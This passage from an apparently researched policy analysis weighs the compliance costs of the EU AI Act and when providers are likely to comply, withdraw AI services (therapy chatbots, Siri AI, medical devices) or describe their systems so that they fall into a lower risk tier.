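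The two documents also differ on whether the cost recurs. Renda and colleagues describe their figure as annual, whereas a European Commission summary table lists the €6,000–7,000 as a one-off cost per system and puts recurring costs at €5,000–8,000. If an outside body has to check the system's documents, that adds €3,000–7,500.

When oversight is assigned to the deployer, the provider still bears some of the cost. A supermarket chain that has to pay someone to supervise a CV tool will pay less for the tool, so v falls. The deduction for testing is more controversial. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a pro-industry think tank, told Tech Monitor that if companies already did this work, there was less need for the law. The Commission replied that people's safety and rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Both points have some force, but only the extra spending on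 testing affects a firm's decision, and a careful firm will have less of it than a careless one.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a paper on how firms might get around the Act, reports that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. The figure comes from other publications, including the interview study by Koh and her colleagues. It closely matches a calculation by Renda and colleagues for a company with 100 employees that launches one product and has no quality management system (a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products). Building such a system and getting the product assessed would cost €193,000–330,050, and keeping everything up to date would cost another €71,400 a year, for a first-year total of up to €401,450.

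| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's impact assessment | One system, at a firm that already has quality management and tests its products | €6,000–7,000 once |
| Renda and colleagues | One system, at a firm that does none of the required work yet; quality management not included | €29,277 a year |
| Renda and colleagues | Upgrading existing quality management, outside audits and one product | €117,750–174,800 once, then €71,400 a year |
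| Renda and colleagues | New quality management, outside audits and one product | €193,000–330,050 once, then €71,400 a year |
| Yew and colleagues | Upper limit for "some AI systems and models" | €400,000 |

So the low figure is the cost of one system at a well-organised firm, and the high one is mostly the cost of organising the firm. Three members of the original research team made this point in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study. They said only a company with no quality management would pay the full amount, and its later products would cost less. They also said the 17% applied in full only to companies that did none of the required work already. Yew and her co-authors cite this article for the 17% but leave out the qualification. Their argument depends on compliance being expensive enough to be worth avoiding,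 and for many small firms a much lower figure would be enough.

Commission staff said that most providers already have quality management systems and that counting the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The impact assessment makes this case for two groups: companies whose products already need outside inspection, which must have such a system, and companies selling facial recognition for public places, which would find no buyers without one. Neither argument covers a small company that sells CV software, but the Act requires that company to have a quality management system too. Adapting an existing system also costs money, according to the researchers' own figures.

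The higher estimates include outside audits and reviews that the CV company does not need because it assesses its own product. Without them, the one-off cost falls to about €125,000–225,000 for a company starting from scratch and €50,000–70,000 for one upgrading an existing system. A company new to quality management would also need a full-time person to run it, at €62,400 a year.

These adjusted figures are probably the closest available to what the CV company would face, but they come from interviews with only one expert on medical software at Philips. When Renda and colleagues put his estimates to a workshop, six of the 11 people who responded thought them the most realistic. Most of the experts there also thought €32 an hour too low for AI specialists. The estimates also predate a 2026 amendment in which the European Union extended a simplified form of quality management from the very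 smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones, which should lower the cost. According to the amendment, delays in preparing for the law had made the burden "heavier than expected".

The companies' decisions in the worked example depend heavily on which estimate is used. Spreading €225,000 over five years and adding the €62,400 salary raises K from 50 to about 107. None of the three companies then complies, even when the chance of being caught is 20%. The CV tool's provider reclassifies, and the providers of the exam and apprenticeship tools withdraw them. With the Commission's estimate of €6,000–7,000, all three would comply even if the chance of being caught were 5%.

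Costs that a firm pays once for all its products are highest per product for companies with only one. A compliance officer costs €62,400, which is €6,240 per product for a company with ten. Small firms also pay more relative to their size, because Renda and colleagues assume that half of most set-up and audit costs do not depend on the number of staff. By their formula, a firm with ten employees and no quality management would pay roughly €177,000–252,000 in its first year, about two-thirds as much as a firm ten times its size. The impact assessment says that large companies have little advantage because most costs recur with each new system. This is true of its own figures, which leave out the cost of setting up quality management.

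Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the €400,000 cost would take 40% of an average small or medium-sized firm's profit. He assumed a profit of €1 million, or 10% of a €10 million turnover. But the Commission put such a firm's average value added, which covers both wages and profits, at only €174,000 a year. Voss's firm is therefore much larger than average, and a firm of average size could not pay €400,000.

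Some of the burden comes from how the AI Act interacts with other laws. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study presented by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and based on 15 interviews and a workshop, found that companies struggled most with overlapping EU rules, such as those on medical devices and financial services. Making the AI Act cheaper to comply with might therefore reduce the total cost of regulation only a little for a company selling diagnostic software.

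Estimates of compliance costs are also of little use in predicting which firms will leave the market. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the EU research for estimating the cost of compliance without examining the burden on small firms or the costs passed on to customers. Some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said that they might avoid making regulated systems. The Commission, in its impact assessment, likewise expected that providers might shift their investment to uses outside the rules. If they do, total spending on compliance will fall and will understate the cost of the law.

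### How far the comparison with banking holds

Banks mostly responded to money-laundering rules by dropping customers. The same model suggests that AI providers will reclassify more and withdraw less, though this is a prediction. Small revenues and fixed costs matter in both fields, but a bank has to check each customer, so it can lose money on a small one. An AI provider prepares one set of documents for a system and can then sell that system to a thousand customers. Once it has paid the fixed cost K, it has little reason to turn away a small shop that wants the cheapest subscription. If it withdraws, it is more likely to drop a whole product or leave a country than to refuse a class of customers.

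Custom-made AI is the exception. According to the impact assessment, many systems are built for a single customer, and the provider may have to pay the fixed costs again for the next customer, for example because the training data are different. A small client of such a provider is in much the same position as the small foreign banks that lost their correspondent banks.

AI providers, like banks, also depend on the conduct of people they cannot watch. Barclays could not see who paid in cash at Dahabshiil's counters, and the CV company cannot see whether a recruiter reads the applications or just rejects everyone with a low score. The Act gives deployers duties of their own, but a scandal at a customer could still expose the provider to an investigation or lost sales. This risk raises l and gives the provider a reason to refuse customers it does not trust. But providers have a milder option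 that banks lack. Yew and colleagues expect them to define a system's intended purpose narrowly, so that a customer who goes beyond it takes over the provider's duties. Providers will therefore probably set more restrictive terms and refuse some customers, but fewer than banks do.

A deployer that loses an AI system can often go back to having people do the work. The supermarket chain can pay people to read CVs, whereas a money-transfer firm without a bank has only slow, expensive or risky ways to move money. Being able to use recruiters instead also limits what the chain will pay for the tool. Suppose the tool saves €40,000 a year in recruiters' time and the chain spends €8,000 a year supervising it. The chain will pay at most €32,000 a year, and if the provider needs more than that to cover K, it won't sell. Withdrawal is therefore more likely than in banking, because neither side loses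 much by giving up. It is also less harmful in most cases, although a rushed recruiter may be no fairer than the software, and nobody has to test the recruiter for bias.

Firms are more likely to choose reclassification when a product is easy to redesign. A software company can delete a feature, rewrite its marketing or add a person who approves each result, perhaps within weeks, whereas a bank cannot change the risks of doing business in Somalia. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Their examples include covering an AI system with a layer of ordinary software, or with a human reviewer, and then arguing that the result is not an AI system. These are mostly hypotheses drawn from other fields, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documentation of firms doing this under the Act. If a court accepted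 such an argument, the provider would have broken no rule, so q would be zero however many inspectors the authority employed, and only a change in the rule would help.

Barclays had seen HSBC's penalty before it began closing accounts, but no authority has fined anyone for breaching the AI Act's high-risk duties, which do not apply yet. For neglecting those duties, a company with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000, the value of S in the worked example. The €35 million or 7% of global revenue that Yew and her colleagues mention is the limit for banned practices. Until an authority imposes a serious fine, many providers will probably assume that q and S are low, which favours reclassification. The first large fine could change their behaviour quickly, and companies like the apprenticeship provider would then withdraw instead of complying.

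Unlike a bank, which has to assess customers it doesn't know, an AI provider assesses its own product and already knows what it does, so it seldom needs to give up business merely because finding out the risk is too expensive. But self-assessment also makes reclassification more likely, because a provider that puts its system in the lighter tier avoids the high-risk duties for as long as no authority disagrees, whereas a bank stays liable for a launderer it has rated as safe.

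## When AI services are withdrawn

Companies withdraw AI services by closing them everywhere, blocking them in one region, delaying their launch there, or dropping only the regulated customers or uses. A delayed product may launch within months, but companies seldom bring back one they have closed.

The withdrawals described here mainly involved medical, privacy or competition law, not the AI Act. The companies' explanations also need checking, because blaming a regulator is less embarrassing than admitting that a product sold badly, and it may help to get the rule changed.

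### Therapy chatbots

Woebot, launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, was a chatbot that used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy in conversations with people who had anxiety and similar problems. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), the company told users in April 2025 that it would retire the app on 30 June. The founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025), a reporter for the health news site STAT, that the app was shut down because of the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA sorts medical devices into classes by risk, so Woebot was withdrawn under a tiered system, though not one written for AI.

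The company's history partly supports her account. In 2021 the FDA gave its product for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which speeds up a review but is not an approval. According to a case study by the Digital Medicine Society, the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's products for adults, adolescents or mothers. So Woebot had served the public without authorisation, and Darcy was complaining about the cost of getting it, not about an order to stop. An app that cannot claim to treat an illness is hard to sell to health insurers. The most likely explanation is that Woebot earned too little to pay for the authorisation that might have raised its income. But weak demand could also be the reason, and Darcy's account alone does not rule it out.

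Slingshot's therapy chatbot, Ash, is an example of regional blocking. In August 2025 Illinois enacted a law under which nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy" through AI unless a licensed professional is responsible (DLA Piper, 2025). Without such a professional, AI may do only administrative and supporting work, which excludes therapeutic conversation (law firm Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery*, 2025). Slingshot stopped people in Illinois from setting up a profile. The law does not ban wellness apps such as the meditation guide Calm (Axios, *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*, 2025), but Slingshot had marketed Ash as the first AI designed for therapy.

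The stated reason is easy to believe because the law prohibited the product as sold. The case is therefore a poor guide to how firms will react to a high-risk tier, where they can pay to comply and stay. Utah chose something closer to a tier. According to Quartz (2026), it allows mental health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are software and users' confidences are protected. A company in Slingshot's position could weigh the cost of complying in Utah against its earnings there, but no compliance measure would have made a stand-alone AI therapist legal in Illinois.

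Slingshot also used the block to lobby, with the app urging people in Illinois to email their legislators about "misguided legislation" that had banned apps like Ash while leaving the chatbots it targeted free to cause harm (Fortune, 2025). A rival app, Earkick, stayed available but changed its description from an AI counsellor to a "chatbot for self care" (The Star, *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*, 2025).

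Joe Braidwood, a technology executive who started the AI therapy platform Yara AI in 2024, left the same market because he thought his product was dangerous. He told Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, that he did not think AI chatbots were safe for people with serious mental health problems. He did not give legal duties as his reason, so this was not a withdrawal in the sense used here. But it is a useful comparison, because a rule that led other providers to the same conclusion would be working as intended.

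### Delayed launches in Europe

In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software update. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals access on equal terms. Apple complained that it would have to give any competing assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. It said the European Commission had rejected its solution, which would have been phased in over 18 months.

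According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a different account. He said that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching new products, and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. During that time, he said, no other assistant would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

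*The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (Mayo, 2026) noted that Siri AI would still launch in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. The AI Act and EU privacy law apply to Macs as much as to phones, but the DMA's access duties cover only Apple's phone and tablet software. This difference between devices supports Apple's claim that the DMA drove its decision. It does not settle the two sides' disagreement over whether Apple could have complied at a reasonable cost.

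Apple's first set of AI features reached EU users in April 2025, about six months after Americans got them in October 2024 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). This time Apple gave no date. The EU's technology commissioner and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, held talks on 30 June that were reported as constructive (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). But in August the Commission published questions and answers that, according to Lefebvre (2026, *Siri AI en Europe*), were rather different from Apple's account.

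Meta's European delays were mainly about privacy law. In June 2024 it postponed the launch of its Meta AI assistant in the EU after the Irish data protection authority asked it to pause training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025 with fewer features than in the United States. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, let developers based in the EU use the text models but not the ones that also process images. Meta had cited an unpredictable regulatory environment, and said the problem was privacy law on training data, not the AI Act. Suppliers of general chatbots can likewise exclude some customers by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms of service.

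The reason for OpenAI's delay is harder to establish. ChatGPT Health, announced in January 2026, lets people connect medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the United Kingdom from early access. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributed the exclusion to local regulations that require additional compliance measures, and Euronews (2026) pointed to stronger health and data rules. The journalists gave these explanations in their own words and did not quote OpenAI for them.

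The AI Act is an unlikely cause of the exclusions, because it is not law in Switzerland or the UK, and its high-risk duties were not yet in force in the EU. Privacy law is a more plausible cause, because all the excluded countries give health data special protection, whereas the United States has no general privacy law. American rules were also becoming lighter. The Reuters report *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps*, published in Deccan Chronicle, mentions that the FDA's commissioner had just promised to limit regulation of software for healthy living.

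But regulation may not explain the whole delay. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI launched the feature in full only in the United States on 23 July 2026. People in Canada and Brazil also had to wait, which suggests that OpenAI was partly starting with its home market.

### App exits after the EU's privacy law

Individual cases don't show how common withdrawals are. The largest measured example in software comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. At the end of 2017, 2.8 million apps were available. Within a year, that number fell by almost a million, or 32%. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

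The economists treat withdrawing an existing app and launching a new one as separate decisions. A developer knows what an existing app earns, and withdraws it when the law takes effect if those earnings do not justify the cost of compliance. Such apps have few users, so their loss does little harm. Developers can only guess what a new app will earn, so if higher costs discourage them from launching apps that look marginal, some apps that would have become popular are never launched. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Using a model of demand, they estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

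Kollnig and Binns (2022) challenged the claim about exits in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, pointing out that Google was clearing out its store at the time. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no similar collapse. If Google deleted an abandoned app, that exit was not the developer's response to privacy law.

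This objection seriously weakens the figure of a third. It weakens the finding on new apps less, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. Launches began to fall before the law took effect, which could be because developers anticipated it or because the market was becoming crowded. The GDPR applies to any app with EU users, wherever its developer is based, so the economists had no clean comparison group of unaffected apps.

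Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The state of Baden-Württemberg funded some of the researchers, but they were not selling apps. The figures may be too low because developers who had left the business could not answer, though people who resent a law may also overstate its effect on them. The survey is still more direct evidence than the fall in the store's catalogue that the GDPR caused some withdrawals, and it suggests a much smaller effect.

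### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, is a closer match for the AI Act. It sorts devices into classes by risk, and all but the lowest class generally need a certificate from an outside body. The EU tightened the rules after a French company, PIP, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Devices already on sale must be certified again under the new rules, so manufacturers have to decide for each product whether to pay for certification.

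For a study commissioned by the Commission, the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed manufacturers early in 2026. Of 152 makers of medical devices, 73 had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021. They could give several reasons:

| Main reasons for stopping a device | Manufacturers (of 73) |
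|---|---|
| Revenue does not justify the cost of re-approval | 46 |
| Low sales | 37 |
| Low profitability | 19 |
| An updated or new product will replace it | 16 |
| End of the product's life cycle | 14 |
| Recalls or safety concerns | 1 |

Re-approval is expensive. Manufacturers put the average cost of a first product certificate at about €195,000 and the median at €100,000. More than half said it took over 19 months to get their products and quality management certified after signing the agreement with the outside certifying body. Sales of a few hundred units a year cannot easily cover the cost, however safe the device is.

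The Commission paid for the work and has an interest in showing that its law works. Industry representatives reviewed the draft questionnaire and helped distribute it. The institute could not calculate a response rate. It received answers from 501 device makers in its first survey and only 152 in this one, and those with a grievance may have been the most willing to keep answering. The 73 are a share of manufacturers rather than of devices, so a company that dropped one old clamp counts the same as one that withdrew half its catalogue.

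The institute also surveyed 49 makers of diagnostic tests, which are covered by a separate regulation. Thirty had stopped selling some tests in the EU, but they mostly cited low sales or replacement by newer products, and none selected the cost of re-approval as a reason. Companies withdraw products for ordinary commercial reasons even in a heavily regulated market, so a count of discontinued products overstates the effect of the rules.

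Industry associations report a worse situation. BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH's *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025) presents answers from 245 manufacturers, most of them German. The associations say they ran the survey to gather evidence for revising the two laws. Forty percent of the manufacturers said they had stopped launching innovations in the EU because of the rules, and more than half of those launched them elsewhere instead, most often in the United States.

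The surveys report different figures for discontinued orphan devices, which serve conditions affecting no more than 12,000 people in the EU a year. The associations found that 14 of the 22 companies that made such devices had discontinued some. In the Austrian institute's survey, five of the 73 companies that had stopped devices said that orphan or niche ones were among them. Most device makers sell no orphan devices, so those five could still be a large share of the companies that do. Both figures are consistent with a problem that affects few manufacturers but is serious for their patients.

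Citeline's *More Than 50% Of EU Clinicians Report Recent Medical Device Shortages* describes a survey by the Biomedical Alliance in Europe in which 53% of clinicians and laboratory staff reported shortages of medical devices, and many had no effective alternative. Because they do not profit from selling devices, they are more credible than manufacturers about whether shortages exist, but they are less well placed to know the cause. By December 2025 the Commission had accepted that the rules needed changing, and RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that the Commission proposed to simplify the route to market.

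### What people use instead

Someone in Illinois who wanted to use Ash can look for a human therapist, download a wellness app, talk to a general chatbot, or do without. A therapist may be the best option but costs more and may have a waiting list, while ChatGPT is available immediately. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, notes that many people use ChatGPT as a therapist although OpenAI does not market it as one, and that it is unclear how the law applies to such use. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* seems very likely to be right in its headline prediction, but it does not report how many people switched.

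People who cannot afford the human alternative or who have an unusual need probably lose the most. The company may lose little, for example when it withdraws a device that barely sold. Delays do less harm than withdrawals. A European iPhone owner without Siri AI can use another company's assistant. If the dispute ends with rivals getting equal access, that owner may eventually have a better choice of assistants than an American.

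If a supermarket chain loses its CV tool and goes back to having people read the applications, some recruiters will probably paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask it for the best five candidates, perhaps without telling their employer, because they have just as many applications to process and a chatbot is easy to open. Nobody would have tested the ranking for bias, kept proper logs or told applicants that AI was involved. The employer could also become the system's provider under the AI Act without knowing it.

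### Telling good exits from bad ones

Bob Morgan, the Illinois legislator who sponsored the therapy law, argued that unlicensed chatbots gave dangerous advice to people in great need. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) summarises a meeting at which FDA advisers listed a patient's undetected deterioration, invented answers and unequal performance among the dangers that need explicit controls. If a product cannot be made safe at a price its users would pay, the market is better off without it. A high-risk tier is therefore partly meant to drive out some products, and one that never did would probably have weak requirements.

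Supporters of a withdrawn product can point to benefits. Slingshot released a study of 300 Ash users, conducted with New York University researchers. ClearHealthCosts (2026) relays reports that the users' anxiety, depression and loneliness improved. The company had an interest in a favorable result, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. Still, banning a helpful service has a downside even if the service was imperfect.

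A withdrawn service should be compared with whatever people use in its place. In an example with invented figures, a state bans a therapy app that 1,000 people there would otherwise use.

| | Users | Helped | Seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stays | 1,000 | 100 | 5 |
| App banned: people use a general chatbot | 600 | 50 | 6 |
| App banned: people see a therapist | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| App banned: people do without | 300 | 0 | 0 |

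If one serious harm counts as much as ten people helped, the app scores 100 − 50 = 50. After the ban, the score falls to 80 − 60 = 20, so the withdrawal is harmful overall. The ban would be an improvement if the app seriously harmed more than eight people in 1,000, instead of five. The result also depends on where people turn after the ban, which a company's safety file does not cover.

Regulators rarely have such figures. But they can find out whether a product failed a safety requirement or its provider withdrew it before testing it, and whether users have an alternative that is at least as safe. They can also ask whether the provider would have kept it on the market if the same protection had cost less, for example through a shared test dataset or a cheaper assessment. If so, the provider withdrew the product because proving its safety was too expensive, not necessarily because it was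 dangerous.

| Withdrawal | Was danger the reason? | What users have instead | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yara AI | Yes, in the founder's judgement | Therapists and other chatbots | Good, unless users moved to something worse |
| Woebot | No, the founder blamed the cost of authorisation | Therapists and general chatbots | Probably harmful |
| Ash in Illinois | The legislature thought so; the company disagreed | Therapists, wellness apps and general chatbots | Uncertain |
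| Siri AI on EU iPhones | No, the dispute is about rivals' access | Other assistants, or Siri AI on a Mac | A small loss, perhaps worth bearing for more competition |
| Orphan device with low sales | Usually unknown | Sometimes nothing | Harmful if the device worked |

The last row is the hardest to judge in practice. One manufacturer told the Austrian institute that it lacked enough clinical data on a high-risk device, and that the studies would have cost too much relative to its revenue from products such as absorbable bone screws. The screws may have been safe, but outsiders cannot tell without the data, and the rule is meant to keep patients from having to guess.

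### When to expect withdrawal

The device survey supports the choice model better than any AI case does. The products most likely to be withdrawn are those that earn too little to cover a fixed cost of compliance. Under the AI Act, these are mostly products from small providers. Large companies are more likely to delay, because they can afford to comply eventually. While they wait, they can bargain with the regulator and keep selling elsewhere, as Apple has done.

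Whether a provider withdraws also depends on the form of the duty. A ban stops it from offering its product as it is, and a requirement for outside approval makes it spend heavily before it can earn anything. Most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list face neither. AI in medical devices does need an outside assessment, often from bodies with long queues, so providers are more likely to withdraw it. South Korea's small fines and grace period give foreign providers little reason yet to block local users.

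A provider is also more likely to withdraw if it cannot easily move its product to a lighter tier. Earkick could call its chatbot a self-care tool, but Slingshot had built Ash's whole identity around therapy. A hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's credit-scoring system is similarly hard to present as something else without making it useless to the buyer.

Withdrawals will probably be timed differently from those under the GDPR and the device rules, which applied to products already on sale. A wave of closures in December 2027 is unlikely because the AI Act mostly spares existing systems until they are significantly redesigned. Most withdrawals will probably be products that companies never launch in the EU and older ones that they abandon when a major redesign is due. Systems for public authorities have a fixed deadline in August 2030, and companies may withdraw those with few buyers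 shortly before then.

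## Describing a system so that it falls into a lower tier

A provider states its own system's intended purpose, so it can sometimes avoid the high-risk tier by changing how it describes the product. The AI Act itself provides one lawful route, the exemption filter, and firms may find others in how they word their manuals, advertisements and contracts. The European Commission addressed most of these routes in draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026. Neither the filter nor the high-risk duties apply yet, so any account of how firms will behave is a prediction.

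### The exemption filter step by step

The filter applies only to systems on the Annex III list of uses. Makers of systems that are high-risk under product safety law cannot use it, however small a task the software performs.

A provider can place a listed system in a lower tier if the system meets any one of four conditions in Article 6, according to the European Commission's online copy. The examples below come from the Commission's draft guidelines.

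| Condition | A system that meets it | A system that does not |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed document | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checks completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
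| It performs a preparatory task | Shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a claim | Recommends how to decide the claim |

The condition on past decisions gives software the largest role. Once an official has finished assessing a benefits claim, the system may flag that colleagues decided similar claims differently. The official may change the decision after a proper review, but the system may not propose an outcome.

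Lawyers could disagree about whether meeting one of the four conditions in Article 6(3) is enough to exempt a system. Before listing the conditions, the article sets a general test, under which a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". In the draft, the Commission rules out any separate assessment of risk and accepts that an exempt system may still pose some risk, but it also wants the conditions read narrowly and in light of the general test. If a system meets a condition on paper but sways decisions in practice, the provider and an authority challenging the exemption could both cite the draft in support.

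A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement. This rule covers staff as well as applicants, so software that compares recruiters' decisions with past ones loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

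A provider that gets past both steps writes its own assessment before the product goes on sale. The assessment describes the system's intended purpose and explains why the system is on the list, which condition the provider relies on and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must show the assessment to an authority on request and register the system in an EU database, where the Commission encourages customers to check the claim. When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, it kept the registration duty but deleted two items from the form, including a short summary of the provider's grounds. Customers can still see which condition a provider relies on, but they have to ask for the reasoning.

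A valid exemption frees both the provider and the deployer from the high-risk duties. If an authority decides that a provider misclassified a system to escape those duties, it can order the provider to comply and can also fine it.

### The CV tool in two versions

Suppose the software company sells its CV tool in two versions. The ranking version scores each applicant against the job description and lists the highest scores first. The database version extracts degrees, jobs and dates from the same CVs and stores them where recruiters can search them.

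| Step | Ranking version | Database version |
|---|---|---|
| On the Annex III list? | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow procedural task? | No, scoring people involves judgement | Yes, it only reorganises information |
| Improves finished human work? | No, the recruiter has not assessed anyone yet | No, for the same reason |
| Detects patterns in past decisions? | No | No |
| Preparatory task? | No, it evaluates each applicant | Yes, it indexes CVs before anyone assesses them |
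| Profiling? | Yes, it predicts who would suit the job | No, it evaluates nobody |
| Tier | High-risk | Exempt, once documented and registered |

The company's best argument for the ranking version is that the ranking comes before the recruiter's decision and only prepares for it. The European Commission anticipates this argument in the draft, where output that informs a human decision counts as preparatory only if it is general information. A score for a particular applicant is not general. Even if a court accepted the argument, the tool would stay in the high-risk tier because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

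The database version matches the draft's example of an exempt CV tool almost exactly. The Commission calls that tool's work a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks. The error doesn't change the result, because either condition is enough for an exemption, but it is mildly awkward for the company, which has to name the correct condition in its file.

The boundary is less clear in another of the Commission's examples, in which a recruitment agency uses a high-risk tool to search job sites and its own CV databases. Staff enter criteria such as years of experience and technical skills, and the tool produces a shortlist of matching people. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for "five years in retail, forklift licence" and gets 12 names out of 400 has done something very similar. The sourcing tool appears to be treated differently because it assesses how well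 people match, while the database returns whatever the recruiter asked for. The database would probably become high-risk if the company later added a search that handles loose wording and shows the closest matches first. Software companies make such changes in routine updates, and the product team may not think to tell the lawyers.

Removing the ranking reduces some risks. For example, a model trained on past hires can no longer rank women lower. But if the software fails to recognise a Romanian nursing degree, an applicant who holds one won't appear in any search for nurses, and the supermarket chain has no duty under the high-risk rules to tell her that AI handled her application.

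### Avoidance by scope, exemption or category

Yew and colleagues sort the ways a firm could get around the Act by the part of the law it exploits. A firm could exploit the law's scope by arguing that the Act does not cover its product at all, for instance because the AI runs on servers outside Europe and only a processed result reaches European users. They compare this to seed producers who altered crops using radiation and chemicals when the EU began to regulate genetic modification. The crops had similar qualities but were not legally "genetically modified".

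Firms might also exploit the exemptions for scientific research and open-source software. Yew and her co-authors compare this with Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the whaling rules. A firm might run commercial work as research and then use the results in its products, or release a model as "open source" while withholding what others would need to use it. Neither exemption is much help to the CV company, because the open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems and a tool sold to supermarkets is hard to pass off as solely for research.

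The third target is the categories within the law, and most of the routes below belong here. The firm accepts that the Act applies but claims that its type of AI, level of risk or role in the supply chain is one with fewer duties. Chrysler did something comparable when it designed a 2001 car to count as a "light truck" under American environmental rules.

All of these remain hypotheses. The researchers included only conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. Their analogies, often from outside Europe, make it plausible that AI firms would behave this way, but cannot show how often. Some of the attempts they cite also failed. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to what it did on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case, because the photographs had come from Illinois residents.

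The paper also appeared in June 2025, almost a year before the draft guidelines. If courts follow the Commission's reading, several of these manoeuvres will become ordinary breaches of the Act, which national authorities can fine.

### Narrowing the purpose

The cheapest way to move a system into a lower tier is to rewrite its description. The CV company could keep its ranking function but call the product "an organiser for busy recruitment teams". In the choice model, r, the cost of reclassifying, would then be little more than the fee for writing the new description.

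In the draft, the European Commission responds by reading everything the provider publishes, and limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent throughout. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, concludes that describing a system differently from what it does will not protect the provider. The authority can detect a mismatch by opening the product and looking at the ranking. Having a recruiter approve each result does not change the system's purpose.

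If nothing in a provider's materials presents the product as a hiring tool, and the product has no features made for hiring, the system is not high-risk even if some customers use it to pick staff. The Act treats such use as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. So the draft makes it harder to misdescribe a CV-ranking tool, but a company can still sell a flexible product for an ordinary use that is not listed as high-risk and do little to check how customers use it.

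A provider can also change the tier by choosing its customers. In one of the European Commission's examples, an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf rather than for the police, so the system is not high-risk under the policing entries. Similar software would probably be high-risk if the police, or a private company working for them, used it to assess suspects. Similarly, a system that assesses only companies' creditworthiness is outside the credit-scoring entry, while one that also assesses individuals is within it. These distinctions follow the purpose of the law, since an error about a person's loan or criminal record can damage that person's life. But they also give a provider a reason to label a product "for business lending only" even when it works just as well for assessing individuals.

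### Selling a system as general-purpose

A provider can also describe a system's purpose as broadly as possible. Yew and her co-authors give the example of a tool built to mark pupils' work, which is high-risk. If its developer launched it as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, it could hope for lighter duties while reaching the same classrooms. The researchers suggest that this may already be happening, because companies offer schools products that they describe as general. This is weak evidence of avoidance, since those products may really be general-purpose.

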